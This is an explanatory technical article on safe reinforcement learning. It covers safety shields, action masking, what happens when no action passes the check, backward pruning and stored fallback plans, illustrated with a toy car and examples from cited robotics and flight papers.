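# Fallback actions and penalties when a reinforcement learning agent has no safe action left

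## What it means to have no safe action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things out and receiving a score for the results. Researchers apply it to many systems, such as robots, vehicles and power grids. Because the program will sooner or later try something harmful, designers often add a safety check that lets through only the actions that pass. This works as long as at least one action passes. Sometimes none does, and the system still has to act, since even doing nothing is an action, and usually a bad one for a car at speed.

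### The agent, its rewards and a small car

The *agent* is the program that learns, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the *reward*. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who is never told the correct angle for the handlebars and learns only from staying up or falling over.

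A toy car driving along a row of cells towards an obstacle illustrates these terms. Its state is its speed, from 0 to 4, and the number of free cells between it and the obstacle. At each step it can speed up by 1, keep its speed, or brake by 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. It earns one point for every cell it covers, but nothing on a step in which it hits the obstacle.

The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its *policy*. Learning means improving the policy so that it brings in a larger *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

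return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ near 0, only the next reward matters, and with γ near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. If γ = 0.9 and a car at speed 3 with 3 free cells brakes until it stops, it covers 2 cells, then 1, then none, so its return is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. This return is the *value* of the state under a policy of braking, and a *value function* gives the value of every state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a reward as a measure of how well the agent does immediately and a value as a measure of how well it can expect to do in the long run. Most learning algorithms estimate values because an action with a poor immediate reward may lead to better rewards later.

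To find out which actions are good, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows as a core concept of the field. Because the agent explores during training, a safety check has to be in place then, not just in the finished product.

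### Failure, and the states just before it

Designers can usually list the states that count as disasters, called *failure states*. For the car, these are the states in which it has hit the obstacle. It is harder to identify the earlier states from which failure is unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) illustrate one with a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian ahead but will do so even if it brakes at once. They call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They ask the engineer to list only the failure states, because identifying the irrecoverable ones requires knowing how the system moves. Roboticists call such a state an *inevitable collision state*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to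 aeroplanes near mountainsides, where every path the aircraft can physically fly may end in a crash into the ground.

When the toy car brakes from speed v, it moves v−1 cells, then v−2, and so on down to 0, so it needs v(v−1)/2 free cells to stop. From speed 4, that is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A car at speed 4 with exactly 6 free cells can therefore still stop right in front of the obstacle if it brakes now and keeps braking. With only 5 free cells, it can't avoid a collision. Full braking moves it 3 cells, then 2, and on the third step it hits the obstacle at speed 1. If it instead holds its speed for one step and then brakes, it moves 4 cells, has 1 left, and hits the obstacle at speed 3. No sequence of actions brings the impact speed below 1.

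*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure for all time. The kernel contains every state that is neither a failure state nor irrecoverable. The car is inside its kernel whenever it has at least v(v−1)/2 free cells.

A safety check that forbids only actions that would cause a failure on the very next step can come too late to prevent one. Suppose the car is moving at speed 4 with 9 free cells ahead. Holding speed covers 4 cells without a crash, so the check allows it. With 5 free cells left, a crash is now certain, yet the check still allows both holding and braking. If the car brakes twice, it covers 3 cells and then 2, leaving it at speed 2 with no free cells ahead. The check forbids every action only at this point, two steps after the crash became unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues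 make the general point that a rule that merely keeps the system out of the failure set at each step may become impossible to obey at some later step.

The remedy is to plan backwards from the failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before any sensor could report a fall. Another example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Once its valve is open, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second may flow in. The safety rule covers only the tank's limits and the valve's timing, but the check derived from it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though nothing looks wrong at that point.

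Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, contrasts one-step checks with an offline computation that also deletes the actions leading to states from which the aircraft cannot keep within its limits. A calculation of this kind starts from all the states that are not failures, throws out those in which every action leads to failure or to a state already thrown out, and repeats until a round removes nothing. For the car one can do it by hand:

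- Round one removes six states, in which every available move hits the obstacle at once: speed 2 with no free cell, speed 3 with 0 or 1, and speed 4 with 0, 1 or 2.
- Round two removes three more: speed 3 with 2 free cells, and speed 4 with 3 or 4.
- Round three removes speed 4 with 5 free cells, and then the process stops.

The car has ten irrecoverable states, and a one-step check recognises six of them. The number of rounds, 3, is also the *time to failure*, T, which is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. Thomas and colleagues assume that such a bound exists in every system they treat, which excludes crashes that are certain but arbitrarily far off.

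### The safety check and how to enforce it

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) represents the check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is verified safe in state s and 0 otherwise. An action can score 0 because it is dangerous or because the check could not prove it safe. The actions that score 1 make up the *safe action set* of the state. A sound check never lets a dangerous action into this set, but it may leave harmless ones out.

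An action passes the check only if every state it can lead to is not a failure and has at least one action that also passes. If the car's new speed is w, it moves w cells on this step and needs another w(w−1)/2 to stop, so it needs w(w+1)/2 free cells in total. The table gives the smallest number of free cells at which each action is safe.

| Speed now | Speed up | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
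| 0 | 1 | 0 | not available |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | not available | 10 | 6 |

At speed 4, the car has two safe actions when there are 10 or more free cells, one when there are 6 to 9, and none when there are 5 or fewer.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, requiring an action to be certainly safe may be too strict. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of each action in each state and compares it with a threshold. In one demonstration, agents train on a slippery floor beside lava with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The threshold determines how far from the lava the agent has to stay.

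A *shield* is a component that uses such a check to restrict or replace the agent's actions. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning from work on monitoring ordinary programs and control systems. They proposed that a shield could either come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace its choice only when that choice is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods into three types, which can be distinguished using the example of a car at speed 3 with 7 free cells. Speeding up is unsafe there, while holding speed and braking are both safe.

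*Masking* removes the unsafe action before the agent chooses. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to speeding up, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking, the mask sets the first to zero and divides the other two by their sum, giving 0.6 and 0.4.

With *replacement*, the agent chooses an action first. If it chooses to speed up, the shield substitutes either a random action from the safe action set or the action of a separate failsafe controller, which for a car would normally brake.

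*Projection* also acts after the agent has picked an action, but it replaces an unsafe pick with the closest safe action. If the agent picks speeding up, holding speed is one unit away and braking is two, so the car holds its speed. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a set of discrete actions may not have one.

The choice among the three also affects which actions the agent practises. Projection moves every unsafe choice to the edge of the safe action set, so the agent tries the actions on that edge far more often than those inside it. Similarly, a failsafe controller makes the agent try the controller's single default action more often than others.

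Shields of this type commonly aim for minimum interference, which means leaving the agent alone until it is about to do something unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Minimum interference also allows the agent to operate close to that edge. A car at speed 4 with 6 free cells ahead is safe, but a one-cell error in its distance sensor is enough to make it unsafe.

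### When the set is empty

All three methods assume that at least one action is safe. At speed 4 with 5 free cells, neither available action is safe, so masking sets both probabilities to zero, and renormalizing them means dividing zero by zero. Random replacement has no safe action to sample, and projection has no nearest safe action to find. What the agent does next depends on how the code happens to handle these cases. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) states explicitly that its rule for selecting an action has no solution in this situation, even though the robot must still act.

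In theory, an agent never runs out of safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues require a correct shield to offer at least one action at every step, and they prove that theirs does. Krasowski and colleagues get the same result by induction. If the system starts in a state with a verified action, and every verified action leads only to states that also have one, then the agent always has a verified action. Both proofs assume that the model of the environment covers everything the real environment can do. An empty set of safe actions is therefore a sign that an assumption failed, whether about the starting state, the model, or how far ahead the check looks.

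The safe action set can be empty even when the car can still avoid a crash. Suppose a cautious designer makes the check require one more free cell than the table lists. At speed 4 with 6 free cells, this check rejects both braking and holding, so the safe action set is empty, although braking would stop the car in time. Whether the set is empty depends on the check as well as on the car's actual situation, so an empty set and an irrecoverable state coincide only when the check is exact.

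In the state where they do coincide, speed 4 with 5 free cells, somebody has to decide what the car does, and the options are far from equal. If the car brakes throughout, it hits the obstacle at speed 1 on the third step. If it holds its speed for one step and then brakes, it hits at speed 3 on the second step, and if it holds for both steps, it hits at speed 4. If the obstacle is a person, the extra step gained by braking throughout might even give them time to jump clear. A yes-or-no check gives all these options the same zero, so choosing well among them requires some other measure, ideally one the designer settled before the car was deployed.

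The car can reach this state from speed 4 with 9 free cells by holding its speed when braking is the only safe action. The rewards encourage it to do so. The best safe course covers 3, 3, 2 and 1 cells, for a return of 3 + 2.7 + 1.62 + 0.73 = 8.05. Holding once and then braking covers 4, 3 and 2 cells before the crash, for a return of 4 + 2.7 + 1.62 = 8.32. Both courses cover the same nine cells, but the second has a higher return because it covers them sooner and later rewards are discounted. An agent that learns from these rewards alone will therefore learn to hold its speed and crash.

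The designer can correct that by subtracting a penalty for the crash, the size of which must depend on γ and T. The penalty changes what the agent learns to do at 9 free cells, but it can't help a car that already has only 5. A good emergency manoeuvre can help that car by reducing the speed of impact from 4 to 1. But it doesn't change what the agent learns to do at 9 free cells, because the agent still collects its 8.32 points on the way to the crash.

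## Finding out why the safe set is empty, and preventing it

Engineers who find an empty safe action set in a log should look for its cause before they design a fallback or a penalty, because some causes require neither. In a self-driving car, for example, a programming error can block every action on an open road, and the remedy is to correct the program. If the car truly could not stop in time, the mistake happened some steps earlier, and a better crash response would not fix it.

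### The induction that keeps the set from emptying

Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that the agent always has a verified action. The proof relies on the check accepting an action only if every state it can lead to also has an accepted action. For example, a car at speed 3 with 7 free cells may hold its speed because that leaves 4 free cells, enough to brake to speed 2 with 2 cells left, then to speed 1 with 1 left, and then to a standstill.

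The rule is circular because accepting one action depends on accepting another one later. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The designer can compute in advance a set of states within which the system can always remain, and the check then only has to confirm that every possible next state is in that set. Alternatively, the check can add a sequence of further actions after the proposed one and confirm that the system ends in a state known to be safe. For the car, that sequence is full braking and the safe state is a standstill. Both methods give the same answers for this car, but the second also produces a plan that the system can store for an emergency.

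The proof does not guarantee a safe action in the last state of a fixed-length episode, because that state only has to be free of failure. A check built for ten-step episodes could let the car finish step ten at speed 4 with no free cells. If an engineer later lengthens the episodes to twenty steps without changing the check, the safe sets may be empty from step eleven on.

### Tracing an empty set to its cause

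The induction needs a verified starting state, an agent that carries out only accepted actions, a model that covers everything that can happen, and a check that finishes. These conditions can be tested afterwards only if the program records, at every step, the state, the verdict on each action, the rule behind each rejection, whether the solver finished, the action the system actually carried out, and the next states the model predicted.

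With such a log, the engineer can find the last step at which the safe set was not empty. If there is no such step, the episode began in an unverified state. If the system took an action outside the set at that step, the mask or shield failed. If it took an accepted action but reached a state the model had not predicted, the model is incomplete. If it reached the predicted state, the check is inconsistent, because accepting an action should guarantee that a safe action will be available at the next step. A check that looks only one step ahead does not provide this guarantee.

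| Cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty mask | Running the check again on the logged state accepts an action that the mask blocked | Correct the code |
| Solver out of time | The solver reported a time-out, not a proof that no action is safe | Use a stored plan now, then start earlier or look less far ahead |
| Contradictory rules | Removing one rule makes an action acceptable again | Rank the rules and give up the lowest |
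| Disturbance or other agent outside the model | The observed next state differs from every predicted one | Use the fallback now, then widen the model |
| Over-cautious check | A search of the model finds a sequence of actions that avoids failure | Replace worst-case guesses with measurements |
| Irrecoverable state | An exhaustive search finds no such sequence | Take the least harmful action, then correct the step that led there |

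It makes sense to run the tests in the order of the rows, since rerunning the check takes little compute and an exhaustive search takes a lot. Some mask errors are easy to recognise. If the program that builds the mask uses 1 for "allowed" and the program that reads it treats 1 as "blocked", the set is empty exactly where every action is safe. The car would then have an empty set at speed 1 with 50 free cells, but not in places where only some of the actions are dangerous. A mask that arrives one step late is harder to spot, because it is right most of the time.

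Time-outs need their own entry in the log because many programs treat "not verified" and "unsafe" alike. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which calculates risks while a two-player version of Snake is running, illustrates how abruptly time-outs can appear. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three. An engineer who tests only the average would approve 20 steps and then find occasional empty sets in play. The method gains time by calculating the risks at the next junction while the snake is still heading there.

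The engineer can find a gap in the model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose the car is at speed 4 with 6 free cells and brakes. The model predicts speed 3 with 3 free cells, but the log shows speed 3 with 2, from which the car can't stop. Either the car slid one cell further than expected or the obstacle moved one cell closer. The log should record the positions of both, because the distance between them doesn't show which one happened. The engineer can then tell whether to improve the model of the road or the model of whoever is moving the obstacle.

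The last two rows of the table need a search for an action sequence that avoids failure. Finding one proves that the state was recoverable, but failing to find one proves that it was irrecoverable only if the search was exhaustive. An exhaustive search is easy for the car because it has at most three actions per step and every irrecoverable state leads to a crash within three steps, so there are at most 27 sequences to check. In a system with continuous controls, a search may never be conclusive. If the car avoids a crash in practice, that doesn't prove the check was too cautious, since the car may have stopped only because the road happened to be dry.

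### Building disturbances into the check

Backward pruning can account for disturbances once the engineer knows which to expect. Könighofer and colleagues treat the environment as the agent's opponent in a game. Each round of pruning then also removes any state where the environment can respond to every possible action with a move that leads to failure or to a state already removed. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph of states and moves.

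On a wet road, the car may slide one extra cell on any step in which it moves, so braking now uses up to 4 cells from speed 4, up to 3 from speed 3, and up to 2 from speed 2. Round one removes nine states: speed 2 with 0 or 1 free cells, speed 3 with 0 to 2, and speed 4 with 0 to 3. Round two removes speed 3 with 3 or 4 free cells and speed 4 with 4 to 6, because a slide from any of these states can end in a state that round one removed. Round three removes speed 4 with 7 or 8 free cells, and then the process stops.

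| Speed | Free cells needed on a dry road | Free cells needed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |

The wet road increases the number of removed states from ten to sixteen. The car can still recover from the six extra states by stopping if it doesn't slide, but recovery isn't guaranteed. Accounting for slides also means that the car needs 14 free cells instead of 10 to hold speed 4, so it must slow down earlier even on days when it never slides.

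Rastgoftar applied backward pruning to a simulated hypersonic aircraft, whose state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. Each of the agent's 20 actions combines one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. Since the state varies continuously, Rastgoftar divided it into roughly 10,000 cells. The hard limits apply to air pressure on the vehicle, load, heating and speed, which must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15. An action remains in the mask only if the next state is within these limits and lies in a cell that survived the pruning. Every surviving cell keeps between 1 and 20 actions, with the fewest near the limits. In a simulated flight that began with too steep a flight-path angle, the trained agent brought the aircraft back to its normal range without breaking a hard limit.

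The method guarantees a non-empty set only for the simplified model with its 10,000 cells. Rastgoftar tests each action from one representative state per cell, but the same action may take an aircraft elsewhere in that cell to a different place. The car would have the same problem if its program grouped distances in pairs and treated 9 free cells as 10. At speed 4, holding is safe with 10 free cells, so the mask would allow it. A car that really had 9 would then arrive at 5 and be unable to stop. Testing every state in a cell, or an overestimate of where those states can lead, would fix this but make the safe set smaller. Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty in the aircraft model to future work, and the training procedure includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit. The published plots follow a single flight, with no one-step mask for comparison, so they don't show how many empty sets the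 pruning prevents.

### Making the check less cautious

If a designer adds every conceivable disturbance to the model, the safe set will be empty in places where the system could operate well. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by measuring the disturbance on a small quadrotor as it flew. The drone passed through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its propellers bounced off the walls and pushed it around. At every step, their program subtracted the predicted state from the observed one and logged the difference as the disturbance. A regression model used the recent log to predict the mean and standard deviation of the next disturbances. The safety check then allowed for three standard deviations either side of the mean.

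For comparison, they flew the same route with fixed worst-case limits, making five flights with each version. Inside the canyon, the check accepted an average of 24.99% of the learned controller's actions with the fixed limits and 63.1% with the learned limits. In the narrowest part, the fixed limits caused long runs of rejections, during which a conventional backup controller flew the drone, while the learned limits caused only scattered rejections.

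These percentages measure how often the check accepted an action. A looser check always accepts more actions, so its safety has to be judged by whether the real disturbances stayed inside the predicted limits. The flight plots show that they mostly did. Hadjiloizou and colleagues state in their abstract that the method does not compromise safety, but in their conclusion they say only that it has the potential not to. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that is one every seven or eight seconds in each direction of movement. A single disturbance of this size need not cause a crash, because the check assumes the worst permitted disturbance at every step it looks ahead. The researchers also point out that their method does not cover someone suddenly pushing the drone.

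The rule for accepting an action can also be too strict. In this study, an action passes only if the drone would avoid all obstacles and could then return to its current state. That suits an aircraft that can hover and fly backwards. The toy car has no reverse gear, so the same rule would reject every action that moves it, even with 50 free cells ahead. The induction requires only that some safe action remains, and an engineer who suspects over-caution should compare the rule with that requirement.

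### Rules that cannot all hold

Rules that are each sensible can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a second rule forbids the car to go slower than speed 1, to keep it from blocking the traffic behind it. The car now moves at least one cell closer to the obstacle at every step and must eventually hit it. With 20 free cells and speed 1, both rules hold for 20 steps, and the log looks normal throughout. Backward pruning reveals the conflict before the car moves, because it removes states until none are left. To find which rules conflict, the engineer leaves out one rule at a time and repeats the pruning. If states survive without a particular rule, that rule is part of the conflict.

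In their article in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues write that it is formally impossible to compute a shield if no safe action exists. Their practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible. This works for the car with two contradictory rules, where the designer can drop the minimum speed whenever it conflicts with stopping. It does little for a car already at speed 4 with 5 free cells, because weakening the rule won't make the car stop in time. For such cases the article recommends a fallback strategy that either takes a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allows only the safest action available.

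Lowering the safety requirements sometimes also makes the agent better at its task. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages with a drone in a simulated town where wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps forced the drone to fly around a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it pass between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield. However, it had more collisions during training than with the strict shield.

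Designers may also change what counts as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle for *legal safety*, which does not count an unavoidable collision as unsafe if someone else caused it. This makes a guarantee possible in traffic, where another driver can always cause a crash. But it doesn't protect the people in the car from these collisions, so the car still needs a fallback action when one is unavoidable.

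### Relative risk thresholds

Where outcomes depend on chance, a shield can compare each action with the safest one available instead of a fixed limit, and then its set is never empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give each action a risk, which is the probability of reaching a failure state after that action if the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. With a number δ between 0 and 1, an action passes if

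δ × risk of the action ≤ smallest risk of any action in this state.

Multiplying the smallest risk by δ can't make it larger, so the safest action always passes. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 every action passes.

The table below applies this rule and three others to two states of a car on ice, each with three actions. In one state the road ahead is fairly clear, and in the other the car is in trouble. The entries are the risks of the actions that pass.

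| Rule | Risks 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20 | Risks 0.30, 0.33 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.05 | 0.01, 0.04 | none |
| Relative threshold, δ = 0.5 | 0.01 | all three |
| Fixed limit, otherwise the safest action | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Fixed limit, otherwise anything within 0.05 of the safest | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.33 |

The relative threshold is strict when there is little danger and lax when there is a lot. If the safest action has a risk of 0.30, a δ of 0.5 allows any action with a risk of up to 0.60. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, even an action that is certain to end in a crash is allowed. Jansen and colleagues suggest raising δ to 1 in critical situations, which leaves only the safest action. This doesn't help a car at speed 4 with 5 free cells, because braking and holding both have a risk of exactly 1, even though only braking can lead to a crash at speed 1.

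Other designs scale the chance of staying safe instead of the risk. In an example state in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the safest action has a 0.75 chance of avoiding failure and the threshold is 0.6. A fixed limit would allow actions with at least a 0.6 chance, while a relative limit would allow any with at least 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Copying a threshold from one paper into another's formula can produce a very different shield. For example, if the safest action carries no risk, the formula of Jansen and colleagues blocks every action that carries any, while a relative limit of 0.6 on the chance of safety allows risks of up to 40%.

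Several recent designs keep a fixed limit and switch to a relative one only when no action meets it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* then uses the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action whose probability of safety is within a margin κ of the highest, as in the last row of the table. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar margin in practice, but its definitions assume that an action below the limit always exists. A proof in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) likewise assumes that the agent never gets stuck, and does not specify what the agent does when the shield allows no action. Guarantees of this kind do not cover steps where the safe set is empty, so anyone relying on them should count how often that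 happens in operation.

A relative threshold does not limit the total risk. The shield evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may take another risk at the next step. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which one action is harmless and the other has a 10% chance of failure, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. The shield allows the risky action each time because the agent could still choose the harmless one from then on. An agent that takes the risk four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A fixed limit on each action has the same weakness if the shield does not account for the risks already taken.

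Remembering past risks does not fully solve the problem either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports that when outcomes depend on chance, no shield can strongly guarantee both safety and that safe agents will be left alone. It offers two alternatives: an optimistic shield lets the agent act freely until the risk rises above the threshold, while a pessimistic shield intervenes from the start until the agent's choices have proved safe enough.

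The experiments of Jansen and colleagues show that an agent can lose even when its shield always offers an action. They trained agents on versions of Pac-Man, using a shield with a ten-step lookahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its training games and the unshielded one 4%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the figures were 7% and 1%, and with four ghosts neither agent won any games. The lookahead was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, and once they had, even the safest remaining action was unsafe. In the later Snake experiments, which used a 15-step lookahead, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions, though it faced only one opponent.

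### What the code does with an all-blocked mask

Most masking code comes from games, where a mask removes moves that the rules do not allow. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that such masking keeps the learning procedure mathematically valid and works well even when a large share of the actions is invalid. But a game normally leaves the player some legal move, so a programmer can overlook the case where every action is blocked. That case will eventually occur when the same code is used for a safety mask.

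Written as a formula, with φ equal to 1 for a safe action and 0 for any other, the masked policy is

π′(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s,b) π(b|s), summed over all actions b.

When the mask blocks every action, this formula becomes zero divided by zero, but many programs never evaluate it directly. A neural network usually produces a score for each action, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The program blocks an action by changing its score, and how it changes the score determines what happens when every action is blocked. For example, if three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

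| How the program blocks an action | Result when it blocks all three |
|---|---|
| Multiplies its probability by 0 and divides by the sum | Undefined |
| Replaces its score with −100,000,000 | 1/3 each |
| Adds −1,000 to its score | 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 |
| Adds −100,000,000 to its score, in 32-bit arithmetic | 1/3 each |
| Replaces its score with minus infinity | Undefined |

Replacing all the scores with the same number makes the actions equally likely, so the agent picks one of the forbidden actions at random. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities as they were without the mask, because it multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels out. The fourth row differs from the third only because of rounding. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the scores of 2, 1 and 0 all round to the same value. With 64-bit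 numbers, the probabilities would stay the same as the original ones. Minus infinity gives an undefined result because softmax programs usually subtract the largest score first, and infinity minus infinity has no value.

For the car at speed 4 with 5 free cells, choosing at random is a poor fallback. The gentlest crash, at speed 1, requires braking three times in a row. The car has two possible actions at speed 4 and three at each of the next two steps, so the probability that it brakes all three times is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 18. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score may do worse. When all scores are equal, many programs return the first action in the list. If that is "hold", the car hits the obstacle at speed 4 every time.

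An undefined value is easier to notice than a random or unmasked choice, which causes no error and may come to the engineer's attention only through accidents. Some programs stop with an error when they try to sample from an undefined value. Others continue, and if the value enters a training update, it can spread through the network's parameters and ruin the whole policy.

An engineer can test how a particular library handles an all-blocked mask by passing it scores of 2, 1 and 0 with that mask and comparing the resulting probabilities with the table. The test takes a minute and is worth repeating after every library update, but the production program should not depend on the result. It should check for an empty set before applying the mask and, if the set is empty, log the event with its cause and hand control to the fallback. This check belongs in the part of the program that still has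 the risk of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state but passes the training code only a yes or no for each. The agent then cannot tell a blocked action with a risk of 0.02 from one with a risk of 1, so it cannot pick the safest.

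## Preparing a fallback that is verified in advance

Once the safe action set is empty, the program has one step, often a fraction of a second, to choose a fallback. Finding and verifying a manoeuvre may take longer than that. The search is easier one step earlier, while safe actions are still available, so the program can prepare a fallback before every action and store it in case the next check fails.

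### Storing a plan before each action

The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The program predicts where the action leads and adds a manoeuvre from there to a state that the system can safely hold for ever.
3. The program checks the action and the manoeuvre together. If they pass, it carries out the action and stores the manoeuvre in place of the old one.
4. If they fail, or the check doesn't finish in time, the program carries out the first action of the manoeuvre it stored earlier and keeps the rest.

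The table follows a car that starts at speed 3 with 10 free cells. Its agent never wants to brake.

| Speed | Free cells | Agent proposes | Free cells needed | What the car does | Plan left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | Speed up | 10 | Speeds up | Brake four times |
| 4 | 6 | Hold | 10 | Brakes | Brake three times |
| 3 | 3 | Hold | 6 | Brakes | Brake twice |
| 2 | 1 | Hold | 3 | Brakes | Brake once |
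| 1 | 0 | Hold | 1 | Brakes to a standstill | None needed |

In the second row, the program rejects the agent's choice and falls back on the plan it stored in the first row. It doesn't have to verify braking again, because the car is exactly where the program predicted it would be.

The stored plan also helps when the solver runs out of time. Suppose this happens at speed 4 with 6 free cells, before the program has verified holding or braking. The safe action set is empty, but the car can still brake as planned.

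This applies, one step at a time, the same induction that keeps the safe set from becoming empty, so it depends on the same conditions. On the wet road, for example, the check has to assume the worst slide at every step of the stored plan, not just the next one.

Some systems choose each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe the same safeguard for these systems. If the solver finds no solution, the system follows the action sequence planned at the previous step until it reaches a safe final state or the solver succeeds again. When obstacles move, the set of safe final states can change over time. For example, a car stopped behind a parked lorry may no longer be safe once the lorry moves. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee when the set changes.

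### A robot arm that stops before anyone can reach it

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff applied stored plans to a simulated robot arm working beside a person. The agent chooses a new target for the arm's joints every 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to react if the person suddenly reaches out. A separate program therefore checks the movement every 4 milliseconds. While the arm carries out one short stretch of its path, the program calculates the next stretch and a full stop to follow it. The arm continues if both pass the check, and otherwise carries out the last stop that passed.

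To check a movement, the program encloses each part of the arm and of the person in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Each capsule is large enough to cover everywhere its part could be before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second. The movement passes if none of the arm's capsules overlaps any of the person's. The guarantee also requires cameras or other sensors that measure the person's position within a known error.

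In normal work, the arm's joints can change speed by at most 2 radians per second every second, but the emergency stop allows 10. A joint moving at its top speed of 2 radians per second therefore stops in about a fifth of a second instead of about a second. In that time, a person's hand moving at 2 metres per second covers roughly 40 centimetres instead of 2 metres. A fallback that brakes harder therefore lets the agent work closer to people, as long as the real motors can deliver that braking.

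In an experiment with random targets, the agent without this protection caused dangerous collisions in about 20% of episodes. The protected agent caused none, and both agents reached their target about 65% of the time. In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's direct path. The protected agent learned to go around them, but the unprotected agent didn't and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

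In these figures, a collision counts as dangerous only if the arm was moving. In about 10% of the episodes with random targets, the simulated person walked into the stopped arm. The person followed recorded movements and couldn't react to the arm as a real worker might. Walking into a smooth, stationary arm may do little harm, but an arm holding a blade could injure someone even when stopped. Designers who use this definition of safety should check whether the stationary machine can hurt someone who touches it.

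### Choosing what takes over

Instead of storing a plan, a designer can write a fixed backup controller, such as "brake as hard as possible", and use it every time. It takes almost no computing time and is easy to test. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that it may be the only practical option when working out the whole safe action set takes too long. But it must be able to bring the system to safety from every state in which the program might use it. A stored plan only has to work from the state the system is about to enter, and it can include a swerve or a turn that suits the situation. However, the program has to calculate a new plan at almost every step, and a plan is useless if the system strays far enough from the predicted path.

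The fallback can also be a simpler controller that continues the same task with lower performance. If the toy car is at speed 4 with 9 free cells ahead, full braking stops it after 6. A simpler controller could brake to speed 1, crawl through the remaining 3 cells and then stop. With γ = 0.9, the return is 5.61 for full braking, 7.59 for the crawl and 8.05 for the best safe course. The crawl needs no more room than full braking, because the car can stop from speed 1 without any free cells ahead. More complicated controllers need their own safety proof, even if they are old or contain no neural network.

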